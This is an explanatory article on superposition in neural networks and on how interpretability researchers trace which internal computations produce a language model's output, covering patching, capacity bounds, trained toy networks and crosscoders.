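# Superposition in neural networks and the problem of tracing which computations produce a model's output

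## How a transformer builds its output, and what it means to trace it

Superposition is a way for a neural network to represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions. Researchers proposed it to explain why single neurons in trained networks often respond to several unrelated things. It matters to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, because it makes a network's most obvious parts, its neurons, poor units of explanation. Language models also spread the processing of one property over many parts, and they often contain more than one internal route to the same answer. Any claim to have found the computation behind an output has to account for these problems, whether it comes from a researcher's diagram of the network or from reasoning that the model wrote out.

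A researcher who has a model's weights can record every number the model computes, but it is hard to explain which of those numbers mattered in a way that is both correct and short enough to understand.

### The running sum

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run of the network is called a forward pass.

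At each token's position the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that starts out as an encoding of the token. The vector then goes through a stack of layers with two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions, so that a head working at the word "in" can bring over something from the word "Colosseum" earlier in the sentence. An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which adds up its inputs with certain weights and puts the total through a simple non-linear function. Heads and MLP blocks don't overwrite the vector. They add to it, and the running total is what researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write its state after layer $\ell$ as

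$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the encoding of the tokens and the other terms are what the heads and the MLP block of each layer added. The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which for any one input amounts roughly to reweighting the terms.

The output scores, or logits, can be split up in the same way, since each is close to a weighted sum of the entries in the final vector. For example, a model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If the logit for "Rome" is 5 higher than the logit for "Paris", that difference could be made up of +4 from an MLP block, +2 from one attention head and −1 from another. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend such logit differences over probabilities because a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the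 probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have contributed.

This breakdown doesn't yet explain the output, because each component computes its contribution from the running sum. The head's +2 may depend on something that an MLP block wrote ten layers earlier. The sum also has many terms. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied five models of two to four billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each had between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

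### Features, circuits and written reasoning

A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is French", that a network represents and uses. Researchers usually look for features as directions, which works for many features but not all. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers that the network adds to the vector, adding more of it when the property is more strongly present.

Researchers often find polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, instead of a separate neuron for each feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that fires for pictures of cats and also for pictures of cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) started from such neurons and worked out the idea of superposition in small networks. A network with more features than dimensions cannot place all the features' directions at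 right angles, so some overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This error, called interference, stays tolerable when only a few features are active at once.

Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network with no more features than neurons could still lay its features at an angle to the neurons. Every neuron would then respond to several features, even though no two feature directions overlapped. Bereska and Gavves list noise during training, such as randomly switching off neurons, as another possible cause, since it may push a network to copy one feature onto several neurons. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis, partly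 because the usual methods for extracting features can return interpretable ones even without superposition.

A circuit is a subset of components and connections said to account for one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The working definition in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is a sparse part of the network that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. The paper acknowledges that this makes a circuit depend on the method used to find it.

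Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, which is different from a trace of its computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that this text can mislead readers who take it as an account of the computation.

### Removing and replacing parts

To find out whether a component matters, researchers change it and run the model again. An ablation removes the component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with its average over some set of prompts, and resampling ablation with its value on another prompt.

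Zero ablation and mean ablation remove different things. Suppose a researcher zeroes the MLP block that added 4 points to "Rome". This deletes what the block wrote about the Colosseum, and also anything it writes on every prompt that later layers depend on. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) distinguishes zero ablation of an attention head, which removes both the head's average output and its variation from prompt to prompt, from mean ablation, which removes only the variation. How much this matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on units linked to grammatical rules. In five of seven models, the damage from the two methods correlated almost perfectly (0.988 to 0.999). In GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.54.

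Averages can also be a problem, because the average of several neurons' values can be a state that no input produces. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats Nanda's example of two neurons whose joint values always lie on a circle and whose mean is the circle's centre.

Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value from a run on another, chosen input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites one component's output with the saved value. The experimenter then measures how far the scores have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". The choice of the other prompt determines what the experiment can detect. An Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate the parts that track language. The Louvre prompt cannot reveal a component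 that establishes only that the answer should be a place, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

Patching can go in either direction. Putting the Louvre value into the Colosseum run tests necessity. If "Rome" loses its lead, the model needed the original value to keep its answer. Putting the Colosseum value into the Louvre run tests sufficiency. If "Rome" takes the lead, that value was enough to restore the answer. A component can pass either test and fail the other. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a tiny circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer fires for the combination. The necessity test finds both the head and the neuron. The sufficiency test finds only the neuron, because restoring the head alone leaves the word "Peace" missing. If two components can each produce the answer alone,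 the necessity test finds neither, because the other still produces the answer when one is disturbed.

A whole circuit, by contrast, is usually considered sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour with the rest of the network disabled. Testing for necessity also requires a baseline, because removing any large set of parts does some damage. Li and Subramani therefore subtract the damage done by removing a random set of the same size and make-up.

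Joining single steps into a pathway can also mislead. A head may affect a neuron, and the neuron the output, even though removing the head leaves the output unchanged. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking caused him to survive, but he would also have survived without the boulder.

### What "different combinations" can mean

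In a single forward pass, fixed weights and fixed tokens produce one pattern of activations and one set of scores. The difficulty of tracing that computation therefore doesn't come from the same input activating different combinations of neurons or heads on different occasions. Chance enters only after the forward pass, when software draws the next token.

The literal exceptions come from arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so the order in which a chip adds them can change the result, and that order can depend on how many other users' requests are in the same batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) identifies this batching as a frequent reason why a model gives different text for the same prompt even when the software always picks the top-scoring token. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect in three models by changing only the batch size. At high (32-bit) precision,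 two of the three gave bit-for-bit identical activations for at least 99.9% of prompts. In a common 16-bit format, the activations changed by about 1%, which is rounding error and hardly a new combination of parts.

Mixture-of-experts models are a harder case because a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLP blocks, called experts. When two experts score almost equally, a rounding error can change which one the router picks. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, ran the same texts through one such model on two software systems. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

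Rounding aside, people who speak of different combinations may mean any of five things.

Whether different prompts with the same content or task use the same parts of a model depends heavily on the size of the parts. Li and Subramani selected the top-scoring 10% of parts for each of 1,000 prompts per task. When the parts were attention heads and MLP blocks, a median of 88.6% of each prompt's selection recurred in at least half of the prompts. When the parts were single neurons, the median was 3.9%.

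When a researcher removes a component from a model, later components change what they contribute, so the model processes the same prompt using different parts than before.

The phrase may also refer to several reasoning texts sampled from one prompt. Once two texts differ by a token, the network is processing different inputs, so its activations are expected to differ. Even a change of batch size can cause this. In Khatri's 16-bit runs, it altered the first generated token for 2.1% of prompts, and by the twentieth token a quarter of the pairs had different tokens.

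Researchers may also compare separately trained networks. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues finds fair support for the view that such networks develop recurring computational patterns, and weaker support for the view that their internal representations converge.

Finally, two analyses of the same runs may pick out different parts. Li and Subramani scored heads and MLP blocks with two standard methods. For the same model and task, the two methods' circuits had an overlap (shared parts divided by all parts in either circuit) of only 0.23. One of the methods, applied to two different tasks, gave circuits with an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

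### Sharing, spreading, redundancy and rival descriptions

People who discuss these findings tend to confuse four ideas with one another. A toy network that detects French text is enough to show how they differ.

*Several features share a unit.* One coordinate of the residual stream could hold the strength of "French" minus the strength of "computer code", with later layers reading a positive value as French and a negative one as code. Two features would then share one dimension, which is the smallest case of superposition. The scheme fails on a program with French comments, because the two features cancel. Removing the coordinate destroys both features. Attention heads might share work in a similar way, and *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) sketches a case in which two heads together handle three tasks.

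A single feature can be spread over several neurons. For example, three neurons might each add 1 point for French, and the output might change only when the total reaches 3. If these neurons do nothing else, no other feature uses them, and removing any one of them breaks the behaviour.

The word "distributed" can be confusing here because people also use it for two kinds of representation, which Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls composition and superposition. Suppose a network must represent four colours and four shapes. With one neuron for each coloured shape, it needs sixteen. With composition, it has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, so it needs only eight. A green square then activates two neurons, but "green" still has a neuron to itself. With the densest form of superposition, the network needs only four neurons, and each of the sixteen coloured shapes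 has its own on-off pattern across them. Olah argues that composition and superposition are separate strategies that compete for the same capacity, rather than points on a single scale from local to distributed.

Sometimes several pathways can each produce the same output on their own. If two neurons each detect French independently and either can trigger the output, the behaviour breaks only when both are removed. Mueller compares this to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, so that neither throw was needed to break it. In a variant, the second rock would have hit only if the first had missed. Researchers have found backup heads in language models that work like this second rock. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of the simultaneous kind in a large language model. Parallel contributions in these models more often add up, so each has a measurable effect.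 The output alone doesn't show which pathway produced it. *Router Drift Control* (2026) gives a small proof of this for mixture-of-experts models. If two experts return the same result on some input and everything else is equal, the output probabilities are identical whichever expert the router chose.

Several descriptions of a computation can fit the same test results. Suppose a single neuron triggers the output, and the word "le" appears in every French text in the test set and in no other text. "It detects French" and "it detects the word *le*" then pass every test equally well. Something similar happens with circuits. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated a circuit search on one task, they got different sets of connections that worked interchangeably.

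None of the four properties implies any of the others, since each of these toy networks has one and lacks the other three. A real model may well have all four. Redundancy and rival descriptions are the easiest to confuse, because a search for the smallest sufficient circuit in the network with two French neurons could return either neuron, and two research teams could publish different circuits. Each team would have correctly described part of the network, and removing both neurons together would show this. Removing neurons can't settle whether a neuron detects French or just the word "le", which requires testing the network on a French sentence that doesn't contain "le".

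## Storing and computing more features than there are neurons: the theory

The coordinate that holds "French" minus "computer code" is the smallest case of a scheme that *Toy Models of Superposition* explored in networks with a handful of dimensions. Such a network takes in a list $f$ of $m$ feature values, most of them zero on any one input, and squeezes them into a vector $h$ with only $n$ entries, where $n$ is smaller than $m$:

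$$h = Wf = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_m w_m$$

Each $w_i$ is the direction of one feature. A second step has to get the values back out of $h$. It multiplies $h$ by the same directions, adds a constant to each result and sets negative results to zero:

$$\hat f = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

That last operation is called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimize the squared error between the outputs and the inputs, with extra weight on the features the experimenter has marked as important.

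Before clipping, the estimate for feature $i$ is $f_i$ times the squared length of $w_i$, plus interference. The interference is the sum, over every other active feature $j$, of $f_j$ times the overlap $w_i \cdot w_j$. The theory is mostly about how to keep the interference small or clip it away.

### Two features in one dimension

If the first feature has direction +1 and the second has direction −1, then $h = f_1 - f_2$, and the readouts are ReLU($h$) and ReLU($-h$). When $f_1 = 0.8$ and $f_2 = 0$, $h = 0.8$ and the readouts are 0.8 and 0, both correct. When $f_1 = 0.8$ and $f_2 = 0.5$, $h = 0.3$ and the readouts are 0.3 and 0, so the first feature looks weaker than it is and the second looks absent. No other readout could distinguish this case from $f_1 = 0.3$ and $f_2 = 0$, because both produce the same $h$.

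How much this matters depends on how rare the features are. If each is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on 0.25%. Exactly one is active on 9.5%, so the scheme fails on about one in 39 of the inputs where at least one feature is active. Shi and colleagues calculate the error for features that are either on, with probability $p$, or off. Reserving the dimension for the first feature and always reading the second as off gives an expected squared error of $p$, here 0.05. Sharing the dimension gives $2p^2$, here 0.005.

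Sharing works only because the ReLU clips negative values to zero. Without clipping, the best linear estimate of the first feature is $p + h/2$, which gives 0.55 when only the first feature is on and −0.45 when only the second is. Such a linear readout explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features become. The ReLU readout explains $1 - p/(1-p)$ of it, which is about 95% at $p = 0.05$. Researchers often test for a feature with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict the feature. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that a poor probe score doesn't show that the feature is missing.

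Trained networks do find such arrangements. One network in *Toy Models of Superposition* had 20 features and 5 dimensions. When the features were active on nearly every input, it kept the five most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, starting with the less important ones, which it at first placed in opposite pairs. The same network without the ReLU never stored more than five. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features formed regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. The shape determines what fraction of a dimension each feature occupies, which is two thirds in a triangle and two fifths in a pentagon.

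The triangle fails in much the same way as the opposite pair. With three directions at 120 degrees, the network can exactly recover any feature that is active alone, because the overlaps are negative and the ReLU removes them. But three equally active features add up to zero and look like an empty input. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap positively. The network reduces that interference with a slightly negative constant $b$, which also shrinks the true signal, and compensates by using longer vectors.

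### How much a layer can store

If $m$ directions of length 1 share $n$ dimensions, their squared overlaps add up to at least $m(m-n)/n$, but in a wide layer each overlap can be tiny. Random directions in $n$ dimensions have a squared overlap of $1/n$ on average, so with 4,096 dimensions a typical overlap is about 1/64. If 50 other features are active at strength 1 and their overlaps have random signs, the error on any one reading is about $\sqrt{50}/64$, or 0.11, which is small enough to tell a feature at full strength from an absent one. This estimate depends on how many features are active, not on how many are stored, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions available grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

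Guaranteeing that every possible combination of active features can be read is more demanding, and the width required depends on the reading method. According to Shi and colleagues, a single fixed linear map that reads every combination of $k$ active features needs a width that grows nearly as $k^2$. A procedure that searches, for each input, for the few features that would explain $h$ needs a width that grows roughly as $k$. A neuron can't do this search because it only takes a weighted sum and clips it. A researcher with enough computing time could therefore recover features that the next layer can't read cleanly.

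One numerical result links this picture to full-sized models. If overlaps of size $1/n$ cause the prediction error, the error should fall in proportion to $1/n$ as models get wider. Shi and colleagues report a fit to open language models in which the error fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. The match is suggestive, but they measured interference in the models' output layer, and those measurements don't establish why the error falls.

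### Computing with shared neurons

So far the network has only reproduced its inputs. A language model also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "French recipe" from "French" and "recipe". For on-off features this is a logical AND, and one neuron can compute it as $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 features this way would take 499,500 neurons, one for each pair.

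Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how to do it with far fewer neurons. For example, with the same 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, each neuron could read a random tenth of the features, about 100. Its output is the number of those features that are active minus 1, with a minimum of zero, so it fires only when at least two are active. By chance, about 100 neurons read both "French" and "recipe", and their average output is the readout for "French recipe".

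On a French recipe with no other features active, all 100 neurons output 1, and the readout is 1. On a French legal text, only the neurons that also read "legal" fire, about ten of them, so the readout is about 0.1. On a legal text about medicine, only the neurons that read both "legal" and "medicine" fire, about one of the 100, so the readout is about 0.01. A cut-off at 0.5 separates the French recipe from the other cases. The counts vary from pair to pair, but a false positive would require half of the neurons to read the same third feature. This almost never happens, because each neuron reads that feature with a probability of one tenth.

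The arrangement computes about 50 ANDs per neuron, but it works only when features are sparse, with few active at once. On a French text that contains no recipe, each additional active feature raises the false reading for "French recipe" by about 0.1. With five such features active alongside "French", the reading reaches 0.5.

Hänni and colleagues make the connections thinner as the network grows, so that the errors shrink towards zero. They prove that, for a fixed number of active features, the neurons needed to make all pairs readable grow only as a power of the logarithm of $m$. That sounds better than it is. The power is eight, and as Shi and colleagues point out, the eighth power of the (base-2) logarithm of a million is about 25 billion. If the input features themselves arrive in superposition, the requirement rises to about $\sqrt{m}$ neurons, again ignoring logarithms. (The abstract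 gives $m^{2/3}$, which is the figure for the paper's multi-layer networks.)

Stacking such layers creates a problem because each one starts from the slightly wrong outputs of the one before. Hänni and colleagues insert correcting layers that push values near 0 back to 0 and values near 1 back to 1. With these, a network of width $n$ can imitate a logical circuit with about $n^{1.5}$ gates per layer, on nearly all sufficiently sparse inputs. They only sketch the argument for this. They also mention a follow-up experiment on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, in which small changes to an activation vector barely affected the output. They regard this as weak evidence that the model corrects errors in a similar way.

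### How many features a layer can compute

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives a limit on this kind of sharing by counting. Suppose a network design must be able to compute any list of $m'$ pairwise ANDs, in any order, and only its parameters determine which list it computes. Different lists then need different parameter settings. A given set of 1,000 ANDs can be ordered in $1000!$ ways, so the parameters must carry at least $\log_2(1000!)$ bits, about 8,500. For $m'$ ANDs, the minimum is on the order of $m' \log m'$ bits.

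If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the network needs on the order of $m' \log m'$ parameters. A layer that connects $n$ neurons to $n$ neurons has $n^2$ weights, so with a fixed number of layers, $n$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$. This means $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. For 10,000 neurons, that is about 7.5 million features if the unknown constant is 1. A similar bound holds even if the network is allowed to be wrong on a fixed share of inputs, as long as that share is below one half.

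Adler and Shavit also give a network that comes close to this limit, with on the order of $\sqrt{m'}\,\log m'$ neurons and $m' \log^2 m'$ parameters. The paper's abstract gives the number of neurons as $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$, which would match the lower bound, but the construction in the body is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{\log m'}$. When each input takes part in only a few ANDs, the network assigns each output a random set of neurons, which receives both of that output's inputs. Each neuron belongs to many sets, and later steps remove the effects of this overlap by averaging and clipping. The network makes no errors as long as at most two input features are active. For $v$ active features, the required width grows by a factor of order $v2^v \log m$, where $v2^v$ alone exceeds 10,000 at $v = 10$.

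Hänni and colleagues make all $m^2/2$ ANDs readable with a number of neurons that barely grows with $m$. This doesn't break the limit, because computing all pairs is one fixed task, so the parameters don't have to specify anything about it. Choosing particular ANDs and delivering them in a particular order does take information, but in this construction the readouts hold that information, and the neuron count excludes them.

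A layer can therefore store far more features than it can compute. The number it can store grows exponentially with its width, while the number it can compute, in tasks of this kind, grows a little slower than the square of the width. Shi and colleagues add that this limit applies to a design that must handle every task in the family. A network built for one particular task can be smaller.

### Packing many small networks into one

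A construction known as circuits in superposition extends the idea from ANDs to whole networks. Take $T$ small networks, each with $w$ neurons per layer, and a large network with $n$ neurons per layer, which is too few to give every small network neurons of its own. On any input, only $z$ of the small networks have something to do and the others receive zeros. The construction copies each small neuron onto several large neurons, and each large neuron carries copies from many small networks. The next layer reads a small neuron's value by averaging over the copies, so a clash on one copy does limited damage. The weights of a layer in the large network are then a plain sum:

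$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{T} E_t\, v_t\, U_t$$

Here $v_t$ holds the weights of small network $t$, $U_t$ reads that network's values out of the shared neurons, and $E_t$ spreads the results over the shared neurons of the next layer. The small networks' layers don't have to match the large network's layers one to one, so one layer of a small network could be spread over several layers of the large one.

The number of small networks that fit is about $n^2/w^2$, reduced by logarithmic factors and a factor that grows with $z$. Since a layer has $n^2$ weights in the large network and $w^2$ in a small one, the small networks can together have roughly as many parameters as the large network. The limit arises for the same reason as Adler and Shavit's bound. Specifying $T$ unrelated networks takes $T$ times as many bits as specifying one, and the large network can store those bits only in its weights.

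The first version of the construction, from 2024, underestimated the errors in networks with several layers. A small network's weights remain in the sum even when it is switched off. Active networks leak a little signal into it, its weights transform the leak, and the result leaks back into the active networks one layer later. Unless something suppresses this, the noise grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{Tw/n}$ per layer. That factor exceeds 1 whenever the small networks have more neurons in total ($Tw$) than the large one ($n$), which is the only case where packing is useful.

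A corrected version followed in 2025. It requires each small network to output exactly zero when the network is off and receives only a small disturbance, so that the ReLU removes the leak. Copies of two different small neurons can share at most one large neuron, and the assignment of neurons changes from layer to layer so that the same networks don't keep disturbing each other. Noise can then pass only through neurons that an active network is using, and its average square grows by a roughly constant amount per layer instead of multiplying. The correction did not change the estimate that parameters set the capacity.

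A later test with hand-set weights fell far short of that capacity. The large network was 1,000 neurons wide and each small network needed four, so 250 would have fitted without sharing neurons. The formula gives 62,500 before its reductions, but the test used 557. Each small network had to rotate a two-dimensional vector once in every layer after the first. With one small network active, all 557 did better than a trivial guess for two rotations. With three active, at least one failed on the first rotation. Once noise switched on neurons that should have been silent, those neurons let through more noise, and the errors grew quickly.

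The idea that many networks can share one set of weights is older than circuits in superposition. In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung and colleagues (2019) stored models for several tasks in the same parameters and retrieved each by transforming the inputs with a key for its task. Someone has to supply that key, whereas in circuits in superposition the input itself determines which small networks are active, and several can run at once.

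### Whether training finds such solutions

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not whether ordinary training produces them. The evidence on that question has reversed more than once.

*Toy Models of Superposition* gave an early example of computation in superposition, a network that learned to output the absolute value of sparse features. Computing each feature separately would take two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, but the trained network had fewer neurons than features and shared them. Shi and colleagues describe one trick it learned, in which a feature excites an unrelated output, a second neuron pushes that output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

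Braun and colleagues (2025) then set a seemingly harder task, in which 50 neurons had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features. Their network did better than it would have by handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the others, and they concluded that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues found another explanation. Braun's network also had a connection that carried the input past the neurons, and the inputs arrived along fixed random directions that weren't quite perpendicular. Together these made the task equivalent to computing $\text{ReLU}(f) + Mf$, where $M$ mixes a little of each feature into the targets for the others. When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the advantage disappeared. Shi and colleagues, who review the dispute, note that these results came from single runs without error bars and that the full mechanism remains unexplained.

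Ferreira da Silva (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of the error instead of its square. With squared error, the network again handled half the features and dropped the rest, but with the fourth power it handled all 100 about equally well.

The exponent in the error measure can change which network has the lower average error. In a hypothetical example, one network is exactly right on half the features and off by 1 on the rest, while another is off by 0.75 on every feature. The first network's average error is 0.5 whether errors are squared or raised to the fourth power. The second network's is 0.56 with squared error, which is worse than the first, but 0.32 with the fourth power, which is better.

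The trained solution resembled the random codes of Hänni and colleagues. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the experimenters moved one feature's activation pattern onto the neurons of another, the output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. A three-parameter description of the weights came within a factor of 1.13 of the trained network's loss, while the non-sharing solutions had losses 26 and 28 times as high. This is good evidence that the network computes in superposition. However, it has only one layer of neurons, so noise can't build up as it does when one shared computation feeds another.

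Training doesn't always produce sparse codes like these. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on all pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs, usually with three inputs active and 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs. Every neuron ended up contributing to every output. Each neuron had only two different input weights, for example 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no discernible pattern. For any pair of inputs, this sorts the neurons into four groups according to the weights they give the two inputs. With a constant of 0.05, and with the other inputs ignored, the groups respond as follows:

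| First input | Second input | Both weights positive | First positive, second negative | First negative, second positive | Both weights negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| off | on | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| on | off | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| on | on | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the inner two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. The other inputs add noise, which is reduced by averaging over the many neurons in each group. The network kept this design even when it had enough neurons to use a separate one for every AND. With about ten or more inputs active, it began to use cruder solutions.

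Newgas and Ferreira da Silva both found that training produces shared neurons, but the amount of sharing per neuron was very different. The difference may come from the task or the error measure. Depth could matter too, because in the corrected packing construction each small network can use only a small fraction of the neurons, since every neuron that lets its signal through also lets noise through. Some learned networks do match a theoretical design. Adler and Shavit's technique gives each output its own set of neurons, and they report that later work found this technique in small networks trained in the usual way. Language models train on the log-probability of the next token, which is neither of the two error measures, and the toy results don't settle which kind of solution that objective favours.

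### What sharing does to a trace

If a language model works at all like these constructions, its individual weights are hard to interpret. A weight of 0.7 might be the sum of 1.0 from one small network and −0.3 from another, and the total doesn't reveal the split. On an input that needs only the first small network, the −0.3 still adds interference. A diagram that shows this connection at strength 0.7 is accurate about the arithmetic the model performed, but it misrepresents the first small network's computation, in which the weight is 1.0. Methods that decompose trained weights try to recover the separate terms.

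Neurons have a similar problem. In the example with 10,000 neurons, each one reads about 100 features and so helps to compute 4,950 different ANDs. An output of 1 indicates that two of those features are active, but only the pattern across other neurons shows which two. A researcher who looked at the neuron on cookery texts might label it "French recipe". The label would fit those texts but fail on legal ones, because the neuron's role depends on what else is active.

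Being able to read a feature from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights already makes every pairwise AND readable by a linear map. A probe that finds "French recipe" in a model's activations may therefore have found a by-product that no later layer uses. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why another researcher could read arbitrary combinations of concepts out of language models, including ones the models had no apparent use for.

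Removal experiments on such a network would also be misleading. Deleting one of the 100 neurons behind "French recipe" lowers the readout from 1 to 0.99, which might suggest that the neuron plays no part. The 100 neurons are a distributed computation, and whether they are also redundant depends on the layer that reads them. If that layer responds only to values above 0.5, neither half of the neurons is enough. If it responds to values above 0.4, either half is enough, and the network has two pathways to the same result, even though the neurons and the weights leading into them are the same in both cases.

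It is unproved how much of this theory applies to trained language models. The sharpest results are for networks of unlimited size whose features are either on or off, with very few on at once. Hänni and colleagues say it is an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse, and that their whole way of looking at the computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused". An upper limit on capacity also doesn't show that models come close to reaching it. For example, a model that completes both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" with "Paris" may use one general mechanism for everything that ends in "Paris". It would then need far fewer independent circuits than it has facts.

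The theory is even less informative about redundancy. The copies in these constructions all perform the same computation, and they exist to average out noise. Two different routes to one answer, such as recalling a sum and working it out, would each take up parameters, so training under a tight capacity limit might be expected to remove one of them. However, none of the bounds rules out keeping both.

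## Features spread across layers and attention heads

In the random code of Hänni and colleagues, about a hundred neurons in one layer could together compute "French recipe". Every layer of a transformer adds to the same residual stream, so the neurons that compute a feature together could also be in different layers. Researchers call it cross-layer superposition when several layers jointly represent more features than they have neurons.

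### Neighbouring layers as one wide layer

If we ignore attention and rescaling, two MLP blocks in a row turn the vector $h_0$ into

$$h_2 = h_0 + F_1(h_0) + F_2\big(h_0 + F_1(h_0)\big)$$

where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are what the blocks add. If the second block ignores whatever the first one wrote, the last term is just $F_2(h_0)$, and the two blocks act as one block with twice as many neurons. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, describe such layers as "almost parallel branches". They think a model might well use them this way when it has more layers than a computation has steps.

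In an extreme case, the 10,000 neurons that compute ANDs of 1,000 features are split at random among ten MLP blocks. The residual stream keeps the input features in one set of directions and the computed features in another, at right angles to the first. No block writes to the input directions, so every neuron receives the same input and gives the same output as it would in a single block. After the tenth block, the residual stream holds exactly what a single block of 10,000 neurons would have written.

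An analyst who studied only one of these blocks would find about ten of the hundred neurons behind "French recipe". Ten neurons are too few to average out the noise. On average, one or two of the other 998 features feed at least half of the ten, so the block might look like a detector for French recipes that also fires on, say, French poetry. Deleting the block would lower the final readout only from 1 to 0.9. The known limits on how many features can be stored apply to a single layer, and Shi and colleagues found no published limit for features spread over several layers.

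Real layers are less independent than this. In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) took Llama 2 7B, an open model with 32 layers, and ran neighbouring layers side by side in pairs, so that neither layer in a pair received the other's output. Doing this from layer 4 to layer 29 raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 6.2 to 9.1. This means the typical probability it gave the correct next token fell by about a third. Triplets did worse than pairs. Surprisingly, the model still worked with many of the connections between neighbouring layers cut, but its predictions worsened too much to call the layers independent.

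*Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) offers a further sign that the layers depend on each other. The experimenters ran the middle layers of the same model in parallel, and performance improved when they passed the result through the parallel block again. The best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the block. This pattern would be expected if some layers need the output of others before they can contribute.

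### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

To look for features in superposition, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(E^\top x + b), \qquad \hat x = Dz + c$$

The vector $z$ has many more entries than $x$, perhaps 16,000 for a vector of 1,000 numbers. Each entry is called a latent. Its column in $E$ is the direction it reads from $x$, and its column in $D$ is the direction it writes to $\hat x$. Training makes $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible while keeping most latents at zero, either by penalizing active latents or by keeping only the largest few. Researchers then look at the texts on which a latent is active and try to name what it represents. A latent may correspond to one of the model's features, but it may also be a fragment of one or a mixture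 of several.

A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream after the fifth block of the scattered network would see every computed feature half finished. A crosscoder avoids this by reading several layers at once:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell E_\ell^\top x_\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat x_\ell = D_\ell z + c_\ell$$

Each latent in a crosscoder has one reading direction and one writing direction per layer. A single latent given the outputs of all ten blocks could add up the ten partial readings of "French recipe". The directions may differ from layer to layer, because the crosscoder treats activity in two layers as one feature if it occurs on the same inputs.

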